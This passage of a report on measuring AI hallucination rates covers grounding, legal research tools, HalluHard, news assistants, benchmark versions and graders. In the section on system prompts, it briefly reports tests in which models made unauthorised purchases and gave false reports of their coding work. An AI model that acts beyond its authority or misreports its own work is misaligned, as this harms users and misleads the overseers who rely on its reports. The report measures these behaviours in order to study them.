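Model A has the lower overall hallucination rate only if summaries make up more than 75% of the work. At 70%, Model B has the lower rate, even though it is much worse at summaries, which are most of what the solicitor uses it for.

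The calculation assumes that both rates are shares of the same thing, such as responses with at least one error. She would need, for example, the share of all AA-Omniscience questions that the model answered wrongly, not the published hallucination rate. The calculation also assumes that the two tests count the same mistakes as errors and that her mix of requests stays roughly constant.

The most doubtful assumption is that each rate applies to her own summaries and questions. Reweighting adjusts for how much of each task she does, but not for differences between the test's examples and hers within a task. If her leases are more like Vectara's complex articles than its simple ones, both the 3% and the 8.1% are too low.

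A small trial on her own material can replace the doubtful figure. She could take 50 leases at random from the past year, have the model summarise them with her usual prompt, and compare each summary with the lease. The sample has to be random because the leases she remembers best are probably the ones that caused trouble, and using those would introduce the same bias as testing on flagged conversations. If 6 of the 50 summaries contain an error, her rate for summaries is about 12%. This is a rough estimate, but it is based on her own leases and prompt. With the same mix of work and the same 20% for questions, the overall estimate rises from 8.1% to 14.4%.

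The person who does the work should help design the trial. Norman and colleagues learned this from building a set of 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political practitioner worked with them on the voting questions and answers. They wrote the medical questions themselves from public material, and a physician supplied the diagnoses afterwards. They concluded that a hallucination measure is neither valid nor useful in practice unless experts take part from the start. In the solicitor's trial, an outsider might count a misspelled street name and a missing break clause as one error each, or might not notice that the break clause was missing.

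If she is choosing between two models, she should test both on the same leases. Otherwise one model may get easier documents and seem more reliable only because of them.

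## What access to documents or web search changes

The 20% error rate for the solicitor's questions applies only when the model answers from memory. If she pastes in the relevant statute or turns on web search, the rate will probably fall. How far it falls depends on whether the model gets the right text and reports it accurately. Companies use "grounding" to mean either of these arrangements, or answers with footnotes, so a product sold as grounded may offer any of the three.

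### Three things called grounding

A user can supply the document. For example, a solicitor might paste in a lease and ask when the tenant may end it early. The model doesn't have to search for anything, so the main risk is that it misreports the lease or adds something to it. Vectara's leaderboard tests how well models stick to a document they are given.

A system can also find documents itself, which is called retrieval. For example, when the solicitor asks how much notice a landlord must give, the system might search a legal database. The answer can then be wrong because the search found the wrong document, even if the model reports that document accurately.

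Finally, citations in an answer don't prove that the system looked anything up. A model with no search tool will write citations from memory if the user asks for them, and a system that does search may not cite the pages it used.

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) tests how well language models answer from a supplied document. Each of its 1,719 examples has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, an instruction to use only that document, and a request, such as for a summary or a list of pros and cons. Three language models from different companies grade each response in two steps. They first reject responses that don't properly address the request, which stops a model from scoring well by writing almost nothing, and then check that the document supports everything in the response. The best score at launch was 83.6%, from an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

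Google's later set of tests scores models separately on tasks with supplied documents, closed-book questions and web search. According to Hacks/Hackers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 31% on the closed-book questions and 73% on the search tasks. The two tests use different questions, so the 42-point difference doesn't measure how much search helped. The model's lower score with supplied documents, 62%, also doesn't show that making a model search for a document is better than supplying it.

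Sometimes the supplied document doesn't contain the answer. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, tested this in August 2026 with 204 questions designed to make models invent a missing figure. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, never invented one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, avoided doing so only 34% of the time when the relevant material was in the middle of a long text, and 28% when it was at the end.

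### One question's path through a retrieval system

Retrieval adds several steps, and each can introduce an error. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested research tools that the two largest American legal publishers sell to lawyers. One of their questions was when the "undue burden" standard applies in US abortion cases. The Supreme Court set that standard in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992 and overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Two of the tools, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, still treated the standard as current law.

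The query is worded as if the undue burden standard still applies somewhere. Many systems convert a query into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then look for documents with similar embeddings. Judges wrote about undue burdens for thirty years, so many of the closest matches will describe the old law.

**The search results.** A ranking by similarity doesn't show whether a decision is still good law. Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned, and displayed a favourable symbol next to it. Ranking by similarity can also return a case that has nothing to do with the question. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. They suspect that it matched because the plaintiff's surname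 was Luther and the short court order used the word "judge" nine times.

**The choice of passage.** Systems often pass excerpts to the model instead of whole documents. The Lexis+ AI answer relied on a passage in *Reynolds* that describes *Casey*. The tool Ask Practical Law AI retrieved three articles that discuss the reversal of *Casey* and of the earlier *Roe v. Wade*, and the title of one mentions the overturning of *Roe*. Either the excerpts left out the reversal or the model didn't use it. Magesh and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they could see the documents the tool had retrieved but not which parts reached the model.

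A model can have the right passage and still misread it. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game Second Life. But the passage it cited describes an announcement by the game's maker, which was the defendant. In several other answers, the tool gave the opposite of what the court had decided.

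The system still has to connect its claims to sources. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the answer first and then added citations, leaving out any case marked as bad law. If so, the statements most likely to be false were the ones with no citation for a lawyer to check.

An answer that accurately repeats what *Reynolds* says about *Casey* is wrong about the law today. Like the misprinted date in the footbridge summary, this is a factual error but not a faithfulness error, so a test that only compares answers with the retrieved text would pass it. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" more strictly than computer scientists usually do, requiring the cited source both to support the claim and to govern the question.

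### How often the legal tools went wrong

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. To test such claims, the researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the study, so they could not later select the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

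People with legal training graded every response by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, or answered correctly without citing anything. The last column below excludes incomplete responses from the total.

| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
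|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had nearly the same hallucination rate, but complete answers from Ask Practical Law AI were about twice as likely to contain a hallucination. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by the publisher's own lawyers, so it often found nothing relevant. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error.

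The advertised promise may have been true in a narrow sense, since the links generally led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could also meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

They also estimated where the errors came from by comparing the answers with the retrieved documents. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated responses but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw, whose tool often found relevant material but misinterpreted it.

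The tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without search. But when only direct answers were counted, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so 17% is not an estimate of how often a lawyer would have encountered an error in ordinary use. The products have also changed since, and LexisNexis released a second version within weeks of the tests. The study does establish that connecting a model to a trusted database did not make its answers trustworthy.

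### Search on well-documented subjects

Running the same test with and without search is a fairer way to measure what search contributes. OpenAI did this in 2025 with the sets of questions on concepts, objects and biographies. One model's rate on biographies reached 37.7% without browsing, but according to OpenAI, none of five models exceeded 5.7% on any set with browsing. The rates for gpt-5-thinking with browsing were apparently 0.7% on concepts, 0.8% on objects and 1.0% on biographies.

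Search also narrowed the gap between subjects. With browsing on, each model's rates on biographies and concepts differed by a factor of at most 2.3, compared with more than three for every model without it. A search can supply a birthplace or job title that the model doesn't know, but there was less room for improvement on concepts. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5 models could reach rates of about 1% on the concept and object questions even without browsing.

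They also report that GPT-5 with search answered 95.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of the answers in the test's key are thought to be wrong, so a model can hardly score higher. These are old results for old models, and they don't show that search had nearly solved the problem, because the questions mostly had short answers or concerned subjects that many web pages cover.

### HalluHard

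HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, tests models on harder questions in longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Some of the legal questions come from the study of legal research tools. The research questions draw on papers published up to 2023, half of them cited more than 1,000 times and half between 5 and 30 times.

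For law, research and medicine, the test works as follows:

1. The model answers an opening question. Its instructions require a citation for every factual claim.
2. A second language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three answers.
3. An automated grader takes up to five claims from each answer, looks for the cited sources and reads their full text where it can, including PDFs.
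4. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as described, or if it doesn't fully support the claim.

To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of these subjects, which gave up to 1,500 claims for each model in each subject. Programmers rarely cite sources, so for code the grader read whole answers instead. It marked an answer as hallucinated if the code tried to install or import something that doesn't exist, or called a function incorrectly.

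| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. Almost all of the improvement for Opus came from research and medicine, where it had done worst without search. The rate went up with search for GPT-5.2 on law and for Opus on code. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that search helped in either case. The average also mixes two different measures, giving the share of bad claims in three subjects the same weight as the share of bad answers in the fourth.

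Without search, every model's hallucination rate varied widely by subject. Rates across the fifteen configurations ranged from 75% to 97% on research questions and from 73% to 96% on medicine, but from 34% to 77% on law. With search, Opus's rates were nearly the same in all four subjects, while GPT-5.2's still ranged from 16% to 53%.

#### Real sources that don't support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference itself was wrong and how often the source did not support the content. With search, Opus's reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%.

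The grader is told to count a claim with a bad reference as a content failure too, because nobody can confirm a claim from a source that doesn't exist. The two rates therefore overlap. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real, correctly described source that doesn't support them.

| Of all claims on research questions | Bad reference | Real source, claim not supported | Real source, claim supported |
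|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search made bad references much rarer for both models, but GPT-5.2 cited real sources that didn't support its claims almost as often with search as without it. In a typical example of this error from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

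They think part of the problem is access. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so a model might have seen a paper's title and summary but not the details it then described. They also found that Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited papers more often, which may explain much of the difference between the two. If so, Opus did better partly by choosing sources it could read.

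HalluHard's grader checks whether the cited source supports each claim, so a true statement attached to the wrong paper fails, and a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims were false. The grader also fails any claim that the source supports only in part, and it rejected one reference because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. In a small sample, its verdicts on content matched those of human annotators about 88% of the time. The rates without search come from an even harder test, in which the model has to cite papers and page numbers from memory.

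This largely explains how search could lower the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models to about 1% on one test but leave GPT-5.2, a newer model, at 38% on another. OpenAI's test checked whether claims about mostly well-known subjects were true, while HalluHard checks whether a particular source supports each claim, often on an obscure point. Asking for a quick account of inflation is closer to OpenAI's test, and writing a literature review is closer to HalluHard.

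#### Later turns and obscure facts

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. The model generates each answer from the whole conversation, including its own earlier mistakes, and Fan and colleagues argue that it then builds on them. Depending on the model, about 4% to 20% of the wrong references in first answers to research questions appeared again later. For Opus 4.5, only 10 of 256 did, so repeated references can't be the whole explanation. In programming the rate fell, apparently because requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

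In a smaller experiment, researchers asked models short questions about little-known artworks and papers, and about ones the researchers had made up. The models tended to decline questions about the invented items and guess about the obscure ones. One possible reason is that a model has picked up just enough about an obscure paper to prompt a guess. If so, tests built on invented names, like the one with "Penapis lusitanica" in HalluLens, could make models look more cautious than they are about real but little-known subjects, which are also the subjects where users have the most reason to turn on search.

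Newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, have since replaced all the leading models in these results. Each company's stronger models did better on HalluHard than its weaker ones, so current rates are probably lower. It would take a new run to find out how much lower, and whether unsupported claims have fallen as fast as bad references.

### AI assistants and the news

News is a difficult case for retrieval because yesterday's accurate article can be wrong today. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to each assistant, in 14 languages. Their journalists then rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the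 separation of opinion from fact.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses. This figure, which news reports often quote, includes accurate answers that lacked context or links, so it isn't a hallucination rate. Significant accuracy problems, the nearest equivalent, affected 20% of responses, and sourcing problems affected 31%.

The assistants differed far more in sourcing than in accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of responses. Someone who chose Perplexity over Gemini for its better citations would have got answers that were easier to check but about as likely to be wrong.

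Gemini's poor result may be partly due to how the journalists phrased their questions. They began each one with a request to use their own organisation's sources where possible. In 54% of its responses, Gemini made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links that included nothing from CBC. The EBU and BBC suggest that it may have been naming the requested source without using it. Few people begin their questions with such a request, so the problem may be less common in ordinary use.

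Many errors came from outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants named him as the current pope in some answers, and Copilot did so in a response that also gave the date of his death. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a 2006 BBC article that may have been accurate at the time. In other cases the source was real and current but unsuitable, as when Gemini used a satirical radio segment to answer a serious question about Elon Musk.

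Responses to questions about fast-moving events had the most problems. 47% of responses about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Readers therefore can't infer much about a particular news question from an average of 20% or 45%.

The BBC had run a similar study six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's responses with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones. All of these products have changed since 2025.

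The journalists were well placed to recognise mistakes about their own reporting, but their employers have a stake in the outcome. The broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. That is a reason for some caution about ratings that depend on judgment, such as whether an answer gave enough context. It matters less for clear factual errors, such as naming the wrong pope.

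### What a citation gives the reader

A citation gives the reader a place to check a claim, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked it. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the news study, described many of the references it saw as "ceremonial citations" that looked like research but didn't support the text. In one answer to a question from a Belgian broadcaster, Perplexity listed nine sources but used only three, and the unused ones included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

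At the rates HalluHard measured, 100 claims about research from Opus 4.5 with search would include about 7 with a bad reference and 23 with a real source that doesn't support them. A reader who checks only that each source exists would catch the 7 and miss the 23. With GPT-5.2, the same check would catch 6 and miss 46. Without search, it would have caught 39 of Opus's 84 bad claims. Search therefore removed a large share of the errors that are easiest to catch, and most of the remaining errors take some reading to find.

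Answers with search and citations still contain fewer errors than answers without them, and a link to the right page often lets a reader check a claim in a minute instead of looking for a source from scratch. To check a claim properly, the reader has to open the source, find the passage and see whether it supports the whole claim. In a court opinion or a news report, the reader also has to check who is speaking. A passage in a court opinion, for example, may describe an argument that the court rejected.

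Even then, the reader has confirmed only that the answer matches its source. The source may still be wrong, out of date or irrelevant to the question. Someone who checks the footbridge summary against the newsletter will find "1931" there, as cited, but will need the town's records to learn that the bridge opened in 1913.

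## Which model, settings and benchmark version a figure describes

Web search is one of several settings that can change a model's hallucination rate. A tester also chooses which version of the model to run, how long it may reason, what instructions it gets and how to handle refusals. A published rate describes one combination of these choices, on one version of a benchmark, at one date, and the model's name alone doesn't identify that combination.

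### OpenAI's launch figures

For part of the day on which OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its launch post gave lower hallucination rates than the 4.2% and 12.2% it gives now. Forlini traced the changes through archived snapshots of the page:

| Time (US Eastern) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
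| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |

OpenAI had withdrawn the post soon after publishing it. The company would not disclose why, but said the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. The lower rates appeared after OpenAI restored the post, around the time most readers could first open it.

A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points". The result depends on the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model), the scaffold (the software around it) and the particular run. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't identify the fix that halved Astra's rate or explain why OpenAI then reversed it. A few percentage points matter much more to a rate of 4.2% than to a score of 90%. The gap between the two models' rates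 hardly changed, from 8.0 points to 7.4, but Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times.

Forlini found a clearer cause for another change, a rise in Sol's score on an internal hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it might go back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The launch post now gives 5.5%.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers who criticised the system card, complained that it "doesn't even include the number of test items" for the hallucination benchmark. That number would help readers interpret the revision. If the test had 200 items, the drop from 4.2% to 2% was about four answers, a difference that could easily occur between two runs of the same model. If it had 10,000, the drop was 220 answers, and chance would be unlikely to explain it.

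Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini he wasn't surprised, because the checkpoint, the computing time and the grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies that revise a figure to report what they changed in the test.

### Reasoning effort

Many recent models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they reason before answering. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), with medium as the default. Artificial Analysis measured Astra's 51% on AA-Omniscience at max. Astra takes more than three minutes to begin answering at max, compared with six seconds at medium, so many of its users have probably never tried the setting used for the 51% figure.

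The effort level behind the 4.2% is unclear. According to a note on OpenAI's launch post, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". On a test where lower is better, this presumably means the lowest rate at any level. If so, Astra's rate at the other levels was the same or higher, and the figures for Astra and Sol may come from different levels.

Artificial Analysis reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% on AA-Omniscience at high effort. Its current results page lists the model at 4% at medium effort. Both figures come from version 1.1 of the test. The results page covers only that version, and the October article uses version 5 of the firm's Intelligence Index, which includes version 1.1 of the test. The questions, formula and grader were the same, so the difference is most likely due to effort, unless Google also changed the model.

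Press reports about Carbon's hallucination rate conflicted. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reported that the rate had risen to 11%, from 4% for Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. Five days later, a headline in Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate" without giving an effort level. That description fits the result at medium effort but not at high effort, where Argon's rate was lower.

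Extra reasoning may raise the rate by leading a model to attempt questions it would otherwise decline. Suppose a model at medium effort gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 2 wrong and declines 48. Its hallucination rate is 2 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 4%. At high effort it attempts eight more, getting five right and three wrong. Its rate is now 5 out of 45, or 11%, although its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) has risen from 48 to 50. A user who can easily spot a wrong answer might prefer high effort, and one who can't might prefer medium.

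More effort doesn't always have this effect. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score on AA-Omniscience both rise slightly from high effort to max, while its hallucination rate works out at between 56% and 59% at each level, and rounding could explain the difference. On the September version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports a larger drop on a test of reasoning over long professional documents, with Neon scoring 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh. No general rule converts a rate at one effort level into a rate at another.

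### From the tested model to the product

Companies usually give a model a system prompt, written instructions that come before the user's request. The OpenAI system card shows how much such instructions can affect error rates, though for errors other than hallucination. In workplace tasks designed to provoke mistakes such as unauthorised purchases, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome 18.8% of the time. When OpenAI added a policy telling the model when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. For Astra it fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

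OpenAI's products normally include instructions meant to stop a model from misreporting its own work, but the company left them out when it tested for false reports during coding. ChatGPT users may therefore see fewer false reports than the test found. The launch post warns more generally that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly from the output in OpenAI's tests, because the system prompts and tools differ. The version of Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat also differs slightly from the one in the launch figures. If a law firm buys research software built on Sol, the software's maker will have added its own instructions and perhaps a search tool.

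Sometimes a second model supplies some of the answers. Artificial Analysis labels its results for Claude Fable 5.2 "Default Fallback". A fallback model answers when the first model refuses a request or its provider blocks the request. When OpenAI tested the earlier Fable 5.1 on medical questions, Anthropic's Opus 5 answered whatever Fable's provider refused. Some of the answers behind Fable 5.2's rate may therefore have come from another model, and a customer who sets up a different fallback, or none, is using a different system from the one tested.

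### When the benchmark changes

Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026, after removing saturated questions, which are questions that nearly every model answers correctly. The effect depends on the measure. Suppose a model attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, and the tester then removes 30 of those 60:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 30 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 20 |
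| Not attempted | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 43% |
| Net score | 40 | 14 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

The model hasn't changed, but its accuracy and net score have fallen sharply. Artificial Analysis warns that most models have lower net scores on v1.1 for this reason. The hallucination rate stays the same because the total it is calculated from never included correct answers.

In the same revision, Artificial Analysis also removed the 600 questions it had published, added new ones and fixed questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. Any of these changes can move the hallucination rate. For example, if five of the 20 answers marked wrong in the table were actually right, correcting the answer key would lower the rate from 50% to 43%.

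The accuracy and net score that Artificial Analysis published for Gemini 4 Argon in September imply a hallucination rate of about 16%, compared with 4% on v1.1. Removing questions that Argon had answered correctly can't explain the drop. The new and repaired questions may have suited Argon better, or Google may have changed the model, since 虎嗅网 reports that the model opened to paying users only in mid-October, after the first test.

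Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Both figures are for max effort and use the same formula. They also use the same grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model that Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted for AA-Omniscience in August and kept for v1.1. But GPT-6 Astra answered the old questions and GPT-6.2 Astra the new ones. The eight-point difference is smaller than the shift in Argon's rate, so it doesn't show that the newer model guesses more. A fair comparison needs both models' rates on v1.1. GPT-6 Astra should have one, because Artificial Analysis has also run it on the current Intelligence Index, which includes v1.1.

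Revisions to a benchmark can change the order of models as well as their scores. On version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, which OpenAI quoted at launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 the day after the launch, and the two models tied at 53. Astra now scores 57 on version 5.

### Old figures and new models

New models come out so often that a rate can be out of date before a buyer finishes comparing products. Gemini 4 Neon came out three weeks after Carbon and was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months.

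A new model can have a higher or lower hallucination rate than the one it replaces. On AA-Omniscience, the rate fell from Sol to Astra but rose from Argon to Carbon, even though Carbon scored nine points higher on the Intelligence Index. Argon and Carbon, both Google models, were tested at high effort on v1.1 of the benchmark. A company that chose Argon because it seldom guesses, then upgraded to Carbon because it was the stronger model, could have ended up with more wrong answers.

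A model can also change without getting a new name. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. If the solicitor tested a model on 50 of her leases in September, she should repeat the trial when the model or its settings change.

### What to report with a rate

Readers need enough detail to tell whether a figure describes the system they use and whether they can compare it with another figure. The table lists the main details for two of the rates above.

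| Detail | OpenAI's 4.2% | Artificial Analysis' 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Reasoning effort | Best result at any level, apparently | High |
| Search or other tools | Not stated | None |
| Benchmark and version | "Internal hallucination benchmark" | AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
| Number of questions | Not stated | 3,000 |
| Attempts at each question | Not stated | One |
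| What the errors are divided by | Not stated | Questions not answered correctly |
| Grader | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Luna, medium effort |
| Date published | September 3, 2026 | October 28, 2026 |

A full report would also include the system prompt, any fallback model and a dated record of corrections. The Astra system card has such a record for some of its other results. For example, in an entry for September 22, OpenAI says it revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the tests.

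Most of this fits in a sentence or two. A news report on Carbon could have read: "In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, set to high effort and without web search, took a test of 3,000 difficult questions. It gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it did not answer correctly."

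## Who or what judged the answers, and how certain the figure is

Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided which of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers were wrong, so Luna's mistakes could make the 11% rate too high or too low. The rate also depends on which questions were in the test. Both effects matter most when a rate is low, because a few wrong verdicts or a few different questions can then double it.

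### Raw output and edited output

Luna graded Carbon's answers before anyone had corrected them, and most benchmarks also grade uncorrected answers. At work, people often edit a draft before anyone relies on it, and some products run a detector that blocks or rewrites suspect answers. A rate for raw drafts will therefore usually be too high for the finished documents, and a rate measured after editing or filtering understates how often the model hallucinates.

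In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, Nakano and Imura (2026) compared 11 AI-drafted summaries from a Kyoto hospital with the patients' records and found at least one error in nine of them (82%). Therapists corrected every draft before filing it, so the figure doesn't show how many errors reached a patient's file.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) checked a model's discharge notes for hallucinations before and after physicians edited them. The model drafted notes for 50 emergency cases in Seoul, and six physicians each edited all 50 drafts. One draft contained a hallucination, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. The hallucination was therefore in 1 of 50 drafts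 (2%) and 1 of 300 edited notes (0.3%). One hallucination is too few to estimate either rate well, and the second rate excludes any errors the physicians added.

An older study of speech recognition has far more errors to count and shows how much the stage of editing matters, though mishearing a doctor isn't hallucination in the sense used here. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) compared three versions of each of 217 notes with careful transcripts of the original recordings.

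| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by the software | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| Edited by a professional transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 7.8% |

Someone could accurately report that 64% of these notes contained a significant error, or that 8% did, depending on which version of the notes they meant. A reader can't use either figure without knowing the version. Sometimes the raw draft is also the final document. In a pilot of an AI tool that writes up consultations, Taylor (2026) found that 143 of 960 notes went unedited.

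The people who counted the errors in the dictated notes also missed some. On a subset of the notes, each of two annotators missed an average of about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors only one of them found were minor changes to everyday words, but about a fifth involved clinical information.

### People, classifiers and models that search

Researchers usually treat human judgment as the standard for testing automatic graders, but it is slow. Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduates to check more than 120 claims from ten HalluHard answers to research questions. The work took about ten hours because they had to understand the academic papers before they could judge the claims. At that pace, checking the 1,500 claims that HalluHard can take from one model in one subject would take about 125 hours. The program that extracts claims for HalluHard's grader also found seven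 valid claims that at least one of the postgraduates had missed.

Most published rates come from automatic graders. Vectara's classifier, HHEM, is small enough to run on thousands of summaries, but it doesn't look anything up.

Other graders are general language models prompted to judge answers, and some can search the web. An older method, SAFE, splits a response into claims and has a model write a series of Google queries for each one. The model then decides whether the results support the claim, but it sees only the short extracts that the search returns. HalluHard's grader stops searching when it has enough evidence, and it can read full texts. SAFE rejected one claim about leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle, because the extracts didn't confirm it, while HalluHard's grader found support in the full text of the cited review.

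### How often automatic graders agree with people

Fan and colleagues compared three automatic graders with the verdicts on which the two postgraduates had settled.

| Comparison | Is the source real and correctly described? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader with the people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
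| SAFE with the people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The automatic graders agreed with the human graders less often than the human graders agreed with each other on whether the source supports the claim. HalluHard's grader came closest, but its lead over the OpenAI model was only about four verdicts on about 120 claims.

Many of the disagreements were about how strict to be. One model cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on teaching struggling physics students, and added sample questions for the teacher to ask. HalluHard's grader rejected the claim because those questions aren't in the book. The human reviewers accepted it because the advice matched her ideas. The two postgraduates also disagreed with each other about strictness, because one wanted the claim's specific terms to appear in the source and the other accepted a paraphrase.

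In a separate check on law, a human annotator reviewed 100 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. The annotator was judging verdicts the grader had already given, which may have encouraged agreement.

### Borderline cases in FaithBench

People can also disagree about whether something deserves to count as a hallucination at all. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, label summaries by ten models. The annotators could choose from three labels for a suspect passage:

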